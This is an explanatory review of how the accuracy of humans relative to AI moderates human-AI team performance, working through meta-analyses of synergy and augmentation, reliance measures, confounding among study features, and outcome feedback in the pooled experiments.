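# Relative human and AI accuracy as a moderator of human-AI team performance

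## How human, AI and joint performance are compared

Many people now use the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in their work. A radiologist may read a scan alongside a classifier's diagnosis, or a moderator may judge a post alongside a model's verdict. Researchers in computer science, psychology and management run experiments to test whether such a human-AI team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, and often it does not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of these experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They found that teams tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

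A moderator is a feature with which the size of an effect varies. The moderator here is relative accuracy, which is human-alone accuracy minus AI-alone accuracy on the same task. It is positive when the human is more accurate and negative when the AI is. The accuracy gap is the absolute value of this difference.

### One task, three conditions

The usual experiment has one task and three conditions. In the human-alone condition, participants work through a set of items, such as photographs to classify, without help. In the AI-alone condition, the researchers run the model on the items and score its answers. In the team condition, participants see the AI's answer with each item and then give the final answer. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. A few experiments instead divided the work beforehand, for instance by having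 a model classify the images on which its confidence was higher than its estimate of the person's, and leaving the rest to the person.

Some experiments recruit separate groups for the human-alone and team conditions, while others put the same people through both. Only the second design shows how much each person gained. Most participants are not professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which used lay people or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In seven of the 22, the researchers simulated the AI, which let them control when its advice was right.

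Researchers most often leave out the AI-alone condition. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) included only papers that reported all three conditions: human alone, AI alone and the team. Their later analysis of experiments with generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), required only the human-alone and team conditions, and gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Only 171 of those comparisons included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, more than nine in ten, the reported results do not show whether the human or the AI was more accurate. However, requiring all three conditions excludes any task that either the person or the AI cannot do alone.

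### Augmentation and synergy

If people working alone answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, an AI working alone answers 80% correctly, and people who see the AI's answers get 78% right, then people with the AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

Compared with the people alone, yes, by 8 percentage points. This difference is *augmentation*: team performance minus human-alone performance. Compared with the AI alone, the team did 2 points worse. *Synergy* is team performance minus that of the better of the two parties working alone, so synergy here is −2 points. Writing H, A and T for the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the team:

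augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

Relative accuracy in this case is −10 points, and augmentation (+8) exceeds synergy (−2) by the same 10 points. This holds whenever the AI is more accurate than the human, while augmentation and synergy are equal when the human is more accurate, because the human is then the better party. If people alone scored 80% and the AI 70%, with the team still at 78%, augmentation and synergy would both be −2 points. A paper that reports only "+8 points with AI" therefore doesn't show whether the team outperformed both the human and the AI or did worse than the AI alone.

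The right comparison depends on the available alternatives. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the AI cannot be used alone, so augmentation is the relevant measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, but argue that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI systems have synergy in mind, since without it one would use whichever of the two is better alone.

### Pooling many experiments

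Experiments measure performance in different units, such as points of accuracy or seconds saved, so their results cannot be averaged directly. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, first converts each result to a common scale. This literature uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard-deviation units, corrected for small samples. If the participants' scores in the invented case have a standard deviation of 10 points, +8 points becomes a g of roughly 0.8 and −2 points roughly −0.2. The correction is small, shrinking g by about 2% with 20 people in each group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign for measures on which lower is better, such as time or errors, so a positive g always means that the team did better than its comparator.

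The value of g depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation had been 20 points, the same 8-point gain would have given a g of 0.4. As a result, g can be 0.4 in one study and 0.8 in another for the same number of extra correct answers.

The next step is to average the values of g across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of doing this in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook. A fixed-effect analysis normally assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and it estimates the average of those effects.

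The choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model can change the average considerably. For example, a large study might have g = 0.5 and a standard error (the uncertainty in the estimate due to chance) of 0.1, and a small study g = −0.4 and a standard error of 0.3. Under the fixed-effect assumption, each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, so the large study counts nine times as much as the small one and the average is 0.41. If the true effects instead vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.6, the random-effects weights are 1 divided by the sum of the squared standard error and 0.6². These weights are nearly equal, and the average drops to 0.09. Vaccaro and colleagues chose random effects because human-AI experiments use different tasks, people, models and screens, and hardly anyone would expect them all to share one true effect. Some experiments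 also supply several results, for example when three versions of an interface share one control group. Their model nests these results within experiments so that it does not treat them as independent.

*Heterogeneity* is the variation between studies that goes beyond chance. It is usually measured by I², the share of the variation in results that sampling error does not account for. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a typical study has a standard error of 0.2, then I² is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. Because I² is a share, it does not show how widely the true effects vary. True effects with a standard deviation of only 0.06, measured by studies with a standard error of 0.02, also give an I² of 90%. I² is above 90% in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' syntheses.

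With heterogeneity that high, a pooled average is a poor predictor of the next experiment's result. An average effect of 0.1 with a between-study standard deviation of 0.6 is compatible with true effects from about −1.1 to 1.3. The confidence interval does not show this range because it describes only uncertainty about the average. Deeks and colleagues point out that it can be very narrow even when results vary widely between studies, if there are many studies.

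So the interesting question becomes why the studies differ, and a *meta-regression* is one way to look into it. This is a regression in which the data points are results of studies and the predictors are features of those studies. For relative accuracy, the simplest predictor is a yes-or-no variable, x, which is 1 if the human leads and 0 if the AI leads:

g = b₀ + b₁x + variation between studies + sampling error

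Here b₀ is the average effect among experiments in which the AI is more accurate than the human, and b₁ is how much the average differs when the human is more accurate. If the two averages were −0.2 and 0.3, b₁ would be 0.5. Testing for a moderator means testing whether b₁ differs from zero. This test can only show an association, because the experiments were not randomly assigned to have a strong or weak AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the moderator results in their 2026 analysis as exploratory for that reason.

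### Reliance

Whether a team gains depends on how the person uses the AI's answers. *Reliance* is how far a person's final answer follows the AI's. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

Most researchers measure reliance with a design in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to the psychology of advice and describes two common measures. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer to the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is the fraction of the distance from their first guess to the AI's that people move. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way,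 a weight of 0.75. Both measures require people to answer once before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected this first answer.

Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, and the invented case shows why that matters. Suppose it has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The following pattern of behaviour is one of many that would produce the 78%.

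| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Correct at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 | the person keeps the shared answer |
| wrong | right | 24 | 16 | 16 switches to the AI's answer, 8 refusals |
| right | wrong | 14 | 6 | 6 refusals, 8 switches to the AI's answer |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | 0 | the person keeps the shared answer |
| | | 100 | 78 | |

*Under-reliance* is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, and this team loses 8 questions that way. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, which loses another 8 questions that the person had right at first. Augmentation is the 16 rescued answers minus the 8 spoiled ones, or +8. Synergy is the 6 AI mistakes that the person avoided minus the 8 correct AI answers that they rejected, or −2. The team would beat this AI only if the person corrected more errors than they introduced.

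Researchers disagree about whether the bottom row counts as over-reliance. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, considers only the advice and the final answer, so it includes the 6 questions that both the person and the AI got wrong, for a total of 14. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the 8 cases in which the person was initially right but switched to the AI's wrong answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) comes close to this narrower count because it compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached unaided. Two experiments in which people behave identically can therefore report quite different rates of over-reliance.

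*Selective reliance* is following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the example, the person's final answer matches the AI's on 72 of the 80 questions that the AI got right (90%) and on 14 of the 20 that it got wrong (70%). This gap is not enough to show selective reliance, because a person who is right 70% of the time and never saw the AI's answers would match 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A better test uses only the questions on which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. On these, the person in the example switches to the AI's answer in 16 of 24 cases when the AI is right (67%) and in 8 of 14 when it is wrong (57%), which is only slightly selective.

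The overall rate of appropriate reliance can also rise without a measurable improvement in how often people catch the AI's mistakes. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the screen presented the advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance.

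### From studies to people

Does relative accuracy predict whether a human-AI team gains? If it does across studies, can we infer anything about individuals from that pattern, for instance that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to follow it?

Vaccaro and colleagues offered something close to that second claim as a possible explanation of their 2024 result, but their data points are averages over groups of participants. In an experiment where people average 70% and the AI scores 80%, some participants may well reach 85% on their own, yet the meta-regression still counts them as less accurate than the AI. Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages risks the *ecological fallacy*.

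## What pooled experiments show about relative accuracy

Researchers who studied alarms and other automated aids described part of this pattern well before 2024. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a paper on people who use automation while busy with a second task, an aid that is more reliable than the person improves performance, but people still do worse than they would by following the aid every time. Augmentation is then positive and synergy negative. As the aid becomes less reliable, people depend on it less, but they may not reduce their reliance enough. Below a reliability of about 75%, they may keep following the aid even if they would do better to ignore it (the paper cites Wickens and Dixon, 2007, among others), so a weak aid can make a strong person perform worse than they would alone.

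The pooled experiments on AI are consistent with this account when the AI is more accurate than the human, but they mostly show the opposite when it is less accurate.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 whose abstracts mentioned people, AI, help or collaboration, and an experiment. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met the criteria. A paper had to test people alone, AI alone and the two together, and report the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition or enough information to calculate them. If a paper showed its results only in a chart, the researchers wrote to its authors, and if nobody answered, they used software to estimate the values from the chart.

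The 74 papers contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each comparing a team with its baseline. The three-level model nests the effect sizes within experiments and separates sampling error, real variation within experiments, and real variation between them. A model that ignored this structure would give too much influence to experiments that tested many interfaces, and its confidence interval would be too narrow.

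On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the humans alone (g = 0.64, from 0.53 to 0.74). If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team scored about 2 points below the better of the two and about 6 points above the humans alone. The teams also scored higher than the AI alone (g = 0.30), but that interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so there may be no difference.

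The synergy average is fairly stable. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one effect size, experiment or paper. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more readily, which can make small experiments show larger effects than big ones. They found no sign of it for synergy, but they did for augmentation (p = 0.002), so the true augmentation is probably somewhat below 0.64. They did not correct for it because many of the available corrections can overshoot. These checks cover only the overall averages, not the split by whether the human or the AI was more accurate alone.

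### Splitting the experiments by who leads

Vaccaro and colleagues then sorted the 370 effect sizes by whether the human or the AI performed better on average when working alone. The AI did in 249 cases and the human in 121. Depending on the experiment, performance could mean time or quality, but 315 of the 370 effect sizes come from decision tasks scored on accuracy. The table gives the average effects from their meta-regressions, with 95% confidence intervals.

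| | AI leads (249) | Human leads (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy (team minus the better party) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Augmentation (team minus human alone) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Team minus AI alone | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

The two synergy averages differ by 1.00, which is b₁ in the meta-regression equation. The F statistic, which compares a difference with its uncertainty, is 81.79 on 1 and 104 degrees of freedom. Because the predictor is yes-or-no, this means the difference is about nine times its standard error. The other features that Vaccaro and colleagues tested had much smaller F statistics, including 15.24 for the type of data and 7.84 for the type of task.

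Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), one of the pooled papers, shows the same contrast on a small scale. It used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. On classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. The AI helped more with the hotel reviews (14 points against 9), but the team there scored 4 points below the AI alone, while the bird team outscored both people alone and the AI alone by at least 9 points.

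So it is synergy that changes sign, not augmentation. People did better with the AI than without it in both groups, and the improvement was larger where the AI led. Where the AI led, the average team finished 0.74 above the people and 0.54 below the AI, a little more than halfway from one to the other. (This is approximate, because the two figures do not divide by the same standard deviation.)

When the human is more accurate than the AI, synergy and augmentation are the same quantity, yet the table gives 0.46 for synergy and 0.40 for augmentation. This is probably because each regression assumes the same between-study variance for both groups of experiments, and that variance is larger for synergy, so the experiments are weighted differently. Vaccaro and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each group. For the experiments where the human is more accurate, this gives 0.39 for both measures,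 which is probably the better estimate of the joint gain. Where the AI is more accurate, the separate models barely change the results (−0.53 for synergy and 0.73 for augmentation).

The overall average of −0.23 depends heavily on how often researchers chose tasks on which the AI was stronger. Weighting −0.54 and 0.46 by the number of effect sizes in each group gives −0.21, close to the overall figure, but weighting the groups equally gives −0.04. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee remarks that studies tend to focus on tasks where AI can perform well.

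### How much the split leaves unexplained

Results still vary widely within each group. For synergy in the experiments where the AI is more accurate than the humans, I² is 98.1% and the variance of the true effects is 1.25, compared with 97.7% and 1.19 for all experiments together. Knowing that the AI is more accurate therefore helps estimate the average effect but does not narrow the range of effects around it.

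We can turn these variances into rough odds of a joint gain if we assume the true effects follow a normal distribution. When the AI is more accurate, the variance of 1.25 means a standard deviation of 1.12. With an average of −0.53, about 32% of true effects would be above zero. When the human is more accurate, the augmentation model measures the same thing, and its variance is 0.49. With an average of 0.39, about 71% of true effects would be above zero.

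Weighted by the number of effect sizes in each group, these odds imply a joint gain in about 45% of cases. The observed share is 44% among the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, so the normal approximation is fairly close.

Some of the exceptions are easy to describe. Three of the 106 experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, and the result that Vaccaro and colleagues describe for each of them runs against the general pattern:

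- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give feedback to an AI system, which then assessed the patient. The therapists alone were 75% accurate and the AI alone 87%, but the combination reached 93%.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) let a model classify some images and pass the rest to a person. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%.
- Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI draft summaries of posts for people to edit. People alone wrote the best summaries, at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI and 5.5 for the edited drafts.

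Three experiments cannot establish much about dividing work, but they show that a team can achieve a joint gain when the AI is stronger and can fail to when the human is stronger.

### What the yes-or-no variable can and cannot show

Vaccaro and colleagues used the yes-or-no version of relative accuracy, so an experiment in which the AI leads by 1 point counts the same as one in which it leads by 30. Their regression can therefore show that average synergy differs between the two groups, but not whether synergy falls steadily as the AI's lead grows, drops sharply near equal accuracy, or peaks there. They also plotted human accuracy against AI accuracy for the 315 accuracy-based effect sizes, and the gains cluster where the human is more accurate. But the plots show only whether each effect is positive or negative, and the paper reports no regression on the size of the accuracy gap.

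The coding also relies on a noisy measurement. Suppose people and the AI are each right 75% of the time, and a team scores 78%. Each experiment tests 50 people working alone, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and uses different people for the team. The average score of those 50 people will typically miss the true 75% by about 1.1 points.

When the measured human-alone average is too low, the experiment counts as one where the AI leads, and augmentation looks like 4.1 points. When it is too high, the human appears to lead, and augmentation looks like 1.9 points. These equal 0.41 and 0.19 in units of g, so chance alone produces a difference of 0.22. Most experiments are probably further from a tie than this example, so chance probably explains at most a modest part of the observed difference of 0.34.

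The error cannot explain the synergy result, because it works in the opposite direction there. In the same example, synergy would appear to be 0.30 where the AI appears to lead and 0.19 where the human appears to lead. The real difference in synergy may be slightly larger than the reported one.

The standard deviation used to calculate g is a further problem. For each condition, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the average and standard deviation of performance across participants, even for the AI alone, where no participants take part. The AI's score for a participant is its average performance on the items that participant saw. If everyone sees the same items, these scores are identical and their standard deviation is zero. If each participant sees a different random set of 20 items, the scores of an AI that is 80% accurate will have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

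The AI's standard deviation affects g because g divides by a standard deviation that combines both conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues do not give their formula, but the usual one averages the two variances when the groups are of equal size. If a team scores 78% and an AI scores 80%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, g is −0.20. If the AI's standard deviation is zero instead, the combined standard deviation falls to 7.1 points and g becomes −0.28, although the team is still 2 points behind.

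Losses where the AI leads may look up to about 40% larger than they would on the scale that applies to gains where the human leads, because an AI's scores can vary less than those of a group of people. If every AI in the sample had a standard deviation of zero, the loss of −0.54 would shrink to about −0.38 on that scale, and the difference between the groups would be 0.84 rather than 1.00.

### How the moderator entered the analysis

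Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and in their supplement they mark each moderator in that plan with an asterisk. Eight of the eleven moderators in the supplement are marked, including the type of task, the type of AI and the presence of an explanation. Whether the human or the AI performed better alone is not marked, and it is also missing from the list of moderators in the paper's methods section.

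According to the published review, the first manuscript had a different title, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, and no moderator analyses. It proposed a ratio for measuring human-AI performance, applied it to 25 recent studies, and reported new experiments with GPT-3, an early language model. In May 2023 the journal asked for a major revision. One referee wrote that they would "love to see a correlational analysis" of the features of studies that do and don't produce a joint gain. The authors then dropped the GPT-3 experiments and the ratio, ran the wider search in July 2023, and added the moderator analyses.

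Chance does not plausibly explain a difference of nine standard errors, even though one feature will often look important by chance when researchers test about a dozen. The missing preregistration matters more for the choices behind the number, such as using a yes-or-no variable instead of the size of the gap. No referee commented on that choice.

In Nature Human Behaviour's review record, one referee expected that either the human or the AI would usually outperform the other on average, and that combining them would then be unlikely to improve average performance. The reply listed five papers that had found a joint gain. The later moderator result fits the referee's expectation when the AI performs better, but not when the human does.

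Another referee, reading the revised version, wondered whether most of the gain over people alone came from a more accurate AI helping a less accurate person. If so, the referee wrote, the same was true of Google, Word and Photoshop, and it would be odd to call this synergy. The authors had been using "weak synergy" for any improvement over the human alone, and they accepted the suggestion to call it augmentation instead. A new referee asked them to report synergy and augmentation separately for experiments where the human was more accurate alone and those where the AI was, so the supplement contains separate models.

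The first public account of the work, MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024), describes the difference between decision tasks and creative ones but does not mention whether the human or the AI was more accurate alone. In it, Vaccaro argues that a combination's success depends on whether their strengths fit together, and need not depend on how well either performs alone. This is compatible with the moderator result, which concerns the difference between their solo accuracies rather than the level of either. Another MIT Sloan article includes tasks on which humans outperform the AI among the situations where a combination is most likely to succeed. That accurately describes past experiments, but it doesn't follow that a team would gain by replacing its AI with a weaker one.

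### Generative AI

The 2024 sample consists mostly of experiments with older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues turned to generative AI and automated the meta-analysis. Agents built on language models search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new papers appear. The researchers started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and the reference lists of twelve earlier reviews. By following citations in both directions, the agents reached 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers.

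The criteria exclude simulated AI, simple predictive models and preprints, and the sample shares almost nothing with the 2024 one, but the results are similar. Across all 1,955 effect sizes, augmentation was 0.53 (from 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (from −0.52 to −0.18), but this estimate comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. It shrank to −0.20 (p = 0.004) when Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outlying experiments. As in 2024, small experiments showed larger augmentation than large ones.

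Whether the human or the AI performed better alone again predicted augmentation (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups did not truly differ). Teams outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Vaccaro and colleagues call relative accuracy the strongest predictor of whether AI helped. This is consistent with the smaller p-values for several other features, because those tests included many more effect sizes. The test for relative accuracy can use only experiments that also measured the AI alone.

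The text of *AutoAnalysis* gives no synergy figure split by whether the human or the AI is more accurate alone, so it does not directly replicate the change of sign. But its augmentation result is relevant, because augmentation and synergy are the same quantity when the human is more accurate. If generative AI added little to the performance of people who were already better than it, synergy in those experiments was also small, and perhaps absent. The 2024 estimate of 0.39 to 0.46 for that group would then not carry over to newer systems. The paper's wording could mean either that AI helped these people, but not by a wide margin, or that it did not help them at all.

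The numbers also depend on how well the agents read the papers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), but they describe this as a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability. They also had a model from a different developer audit 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text review decisions. The disagreements at full-text review arose where the auditing model could not get the full text.

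The auditing agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the data extracted from 30 papers. Even if the auditor would catch every error, this result is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues add that models from different developers may make the same mistakes.

They treat the moderator findings as exploratory for two more reasons. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they ran a separate regression for each feature, which cannot isolate any one feature's contribution when features overlap. They found such an overlap for relative accuracy. The AI's lead was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks such as writing. Grouping experiments by whether people or AI performed better therefore also partly groups them by type of task.

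## Other differences between the studies where humans lead and those where the AI leads

Experiments in which the AI leads tend to differ from those in which the human leads in their data, models and answer formats, as well as in type of task. Any of these might affect whether a team gains, so the difference of 1.00 in synergy between the two groups may not come from relative accuracy alone.

### How confounding arises in a meta-regression

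In each pooled experiment, researchers picked a task, trained or simulated a model, and recruited people. Those choices, not random assignment, determined whether the human or the AI led. A feature that affects synergy and is more common in one group of studies than the other is a *confounder*.

Suppose, for example, that teams lose 0.6 on tables of numbers and gain 0.2 on photographs, no matter who leads. Suppose also that 80% of the experiments where the AI leads use tables, but only 20% of those where the human leads. Average synergy is then −0.44 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. A regression on relative accuracy alone would report a difference of 0.48, although relative accuracy has no effect at all in this example. In general:

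estimated b₁ = true b₁ + c × d

c is how much the other feature changes synergy when the leader stays the same, and d is how much more common that feature is in studies where the human leads. In the example, c is 0.8 (photographs compared with tables) and d is 0.6, so their product is 0.48.

A regression that includes both relative accuracy and data type can separate their effects, provided that some experiments where humans lead use tables and some where the AI leads use photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues instead ran a separate regression for each moderator, both in 2024 and in *AutoAnalysis*. In 2024 they also suspected that features interact, for instance that the effect of an explanation might depend on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect this. A regression with all twelve moderators in their supplement's results table would need about 19 coefficients, with fewer than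 six experiments for each. A regression with relative accuracy and three or four other features looks feasible, and the data are public.

In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, one referee asked for a correlational analysis and suggested following it with experiments that isolate the promising features and test their causal effects.

### Features that go with losses

In the 2024 supplement, losses are especially large for studies with numeric data, shallow models (simpler than deep neural networks), binary outputs (a choice between two answers) or early publication dates. The supplement does not report how often the human leads in each of these subgroups, but we can estimate it from two of its columns.

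Synergy and the comparison with the AI alone are the same quantity when the AI leads, so their averages should match. The two averages differ by 1.74 when the human leads (0.46 and 2.20). Dividing the difference between the averages in a subgroup by 1.74 therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of effect sizes in which the human leads. The difference for shallow models is 0.27, which gives an estimate of 16%.

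| Feature | Synergy | Team minus AI alone | Estimated share where the human leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric data | −1.08 | −1.05 | 2% |
| Image data | 0.07 | 0.69 | 36% |
| Shallow models | −0.59 | −0.32 | 16% |
| Deep learning | −0.02 | 0.61 | 36% |
| Binary outputs | −0.53 | −0.17 | 21% |
| Categorical outputs | 0.11 | 0.87 | 44% |
| Published in 2020 | −0.56 | −0.21 | 20% |
| Published in 2022 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 47% |

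The method assumes that human leads are about equally large in every subgroup, which can't be exactly true. Still, its estimates add up to about 117 effect sizes where the human leads over the four publication years and about 123 over the answer formats, both close to the true number, 121.

All four features seem to be related to whether humans or the AI lead. The relationship is clearest for numeric data, where the AI leads in nearly all comparisons. Teams in those comparisons score 0.84 standard deviations above humans alone and 1.05 below the AI alone, so the AI is ahead of humans by roughly 1.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.3 across all the comparisons in which it leads.

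The type of task probably also explains why the AI leads more often in studies with shallow models. Researchers often use these models on tabular problems, such as predicting house prices or reoffending, where untrained people do poorly, and use deep learning on photographs, which people read well. The link with binary outputs is harder to explain, but they may be common in the same prediction tasks.

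Publication year cannot itself affect a team's performance, so it must stand in for other things that changed between 2020 and 2022. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have focused more on designing experiments that produce a joint gain. If they did so partly by choosing tasks that people are good at, the year is a proxy for whether the human or the AI leads.

Relative accuracy accounts for only part of these differences. If synergy were −0.54 whenever the AI leads and 0.46 whenever the human does, the estimated shares would imply −0.38 for shallow models and −0.18 for deep learning. That difference is about 0.2, compared with an observed difference of 0.57. For the other three pairs in the table, who leads accounts for 30% to 46% of the difference. The rest could come from the features themselves or from the size of the accuracy gap, which the yes-or-no variable ignores.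 When the AI leads, the loss for numeric data is twice the average, and the AI's lead is also unusually large.

Some features can be ruled out as important confounders, at least on their own, because synergy hardly varies with them. Synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, −0.25 with an explanation of the AI's answer, and −0.21 without one. Even if such a feature were spread very unevenly over the two groups of studies, it would explain little of the difference in synergy between them.

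### Outcome feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and recorded features it had not coded that help or hinder learning. The main one was outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case or block of cases. Two coders reviewed every study independently, and the lead author settled disagreements.

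The typical experiment gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. The median number of trials was 30, typically in a single session without practice or feedback. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, and participants never had a second task. For 236 of the effect sizes, people saw the AI's output while they were deciding, so they gave no independent first answer to compare with the final one. Only 10 of the 74 studies (14%) gave outcome feedback in any condition, and they supply 98 effect sizes. None of the ten studies varied feedback experimentally, and only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed over the trials.

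Berger and colleagues then tested feedback as a moderator in meta-regressions, using a Bayesian method that averages over many models, some of which assume publication bias. The numbers below are Hedges' g for synergy, with 95% credible intervals. The Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Starting from even odds, a Bayes factor of 2.36 raises the probability of an effect to 70%, and one of 21 raises it to 95%.

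| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 2.36 |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 21 |

Across all studies, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). Neither group's average differs reliably from zero (Bayes factors of 0.92 and 1.4), so the evidence is weak. Among studies with explanations, the difference is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with good evidence for a loss without feedback (Bayes factor 17.14) and weaker evidence for a gain with it (4.02). In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference (Bayes factor 0.59). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

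This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 effect sizes had both explanations and feedback, and going by the supplement's descriptions, they come from four studies. One of these, a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions, supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, so one team's choice of tasks has a large influence on the results. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The supplement's figures for the ten studies sum to 68 rather than 98, and Berger and colleagues have 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the 2024 supplement has 142.

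Feedback may be confounded with relative accuracy. If the ten studies chose tasks on which people were close to the AI or better, they would show more synergy even if the feedback did nothing. Berger and colleagues tested for confounding by adding the 2024 moderators to the feedback model one at a time, and they report that the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. They do not name the 12 moderators, but the 2024 results table has exactly 12, including whether humans or the AI perform better alone, so one of the models probably contains both feedback and relative accuracy.

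That would be the closest anyone has come to fitting relative accuracy jointly with another feature of these studies. But the paper reports only the direction of the feedback effects, not how much of the difference between human-led and AI-led experiments remains once feedback is in the model. None of the 12 models includes more than one of the 2024 moderators.

Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also think their estimates may be conservative, because most studies average over all trials, including early ones, before people had learned anything. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, they found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

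### Experiments without an identifiable best answer

Participants who get no feedback may still know enough to use the AI well if the experimenter explains how accurate it is and how the scoring works. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examines how often participants are told enough. Its test is whether a perfectly rational participant who took in everything on the screen could have worked out the best response. That response may still turn out to be wrong, just as taking an umbrella is a good decision when the forecast makes rain likely, even if the day stays dry.

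To pass the test, an experiment has to give participants three things:

- the possible answers and the possible states of the world;
- a rule that assigns a score to each combination of the two;
- enough information to work out how likely each state is, given what they see.

The third requirement is the easiest to miss. One of Hullman and colleagues' examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights using a model that predicts delays. Participants learn that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. In a simplified version where the model is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right choice depends on the delay rate. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time, and the participant should not book. If only one flight in ten is delayed,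 the same prediction is correct about 31% of the time, and the participant should book. A researcher who counts how often people "wrongly" followed the AI would therefore be judging them partly on information they weren't given.

Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an earlier survey, all published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer and the study drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of these 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. For 4 studies the papers gave too little detail to tell, and the remaining 25 failed the test. In addition, 14 of the 39 paid participants the same amount whatever they answered, so a participant motivated only by money had no reason to try.

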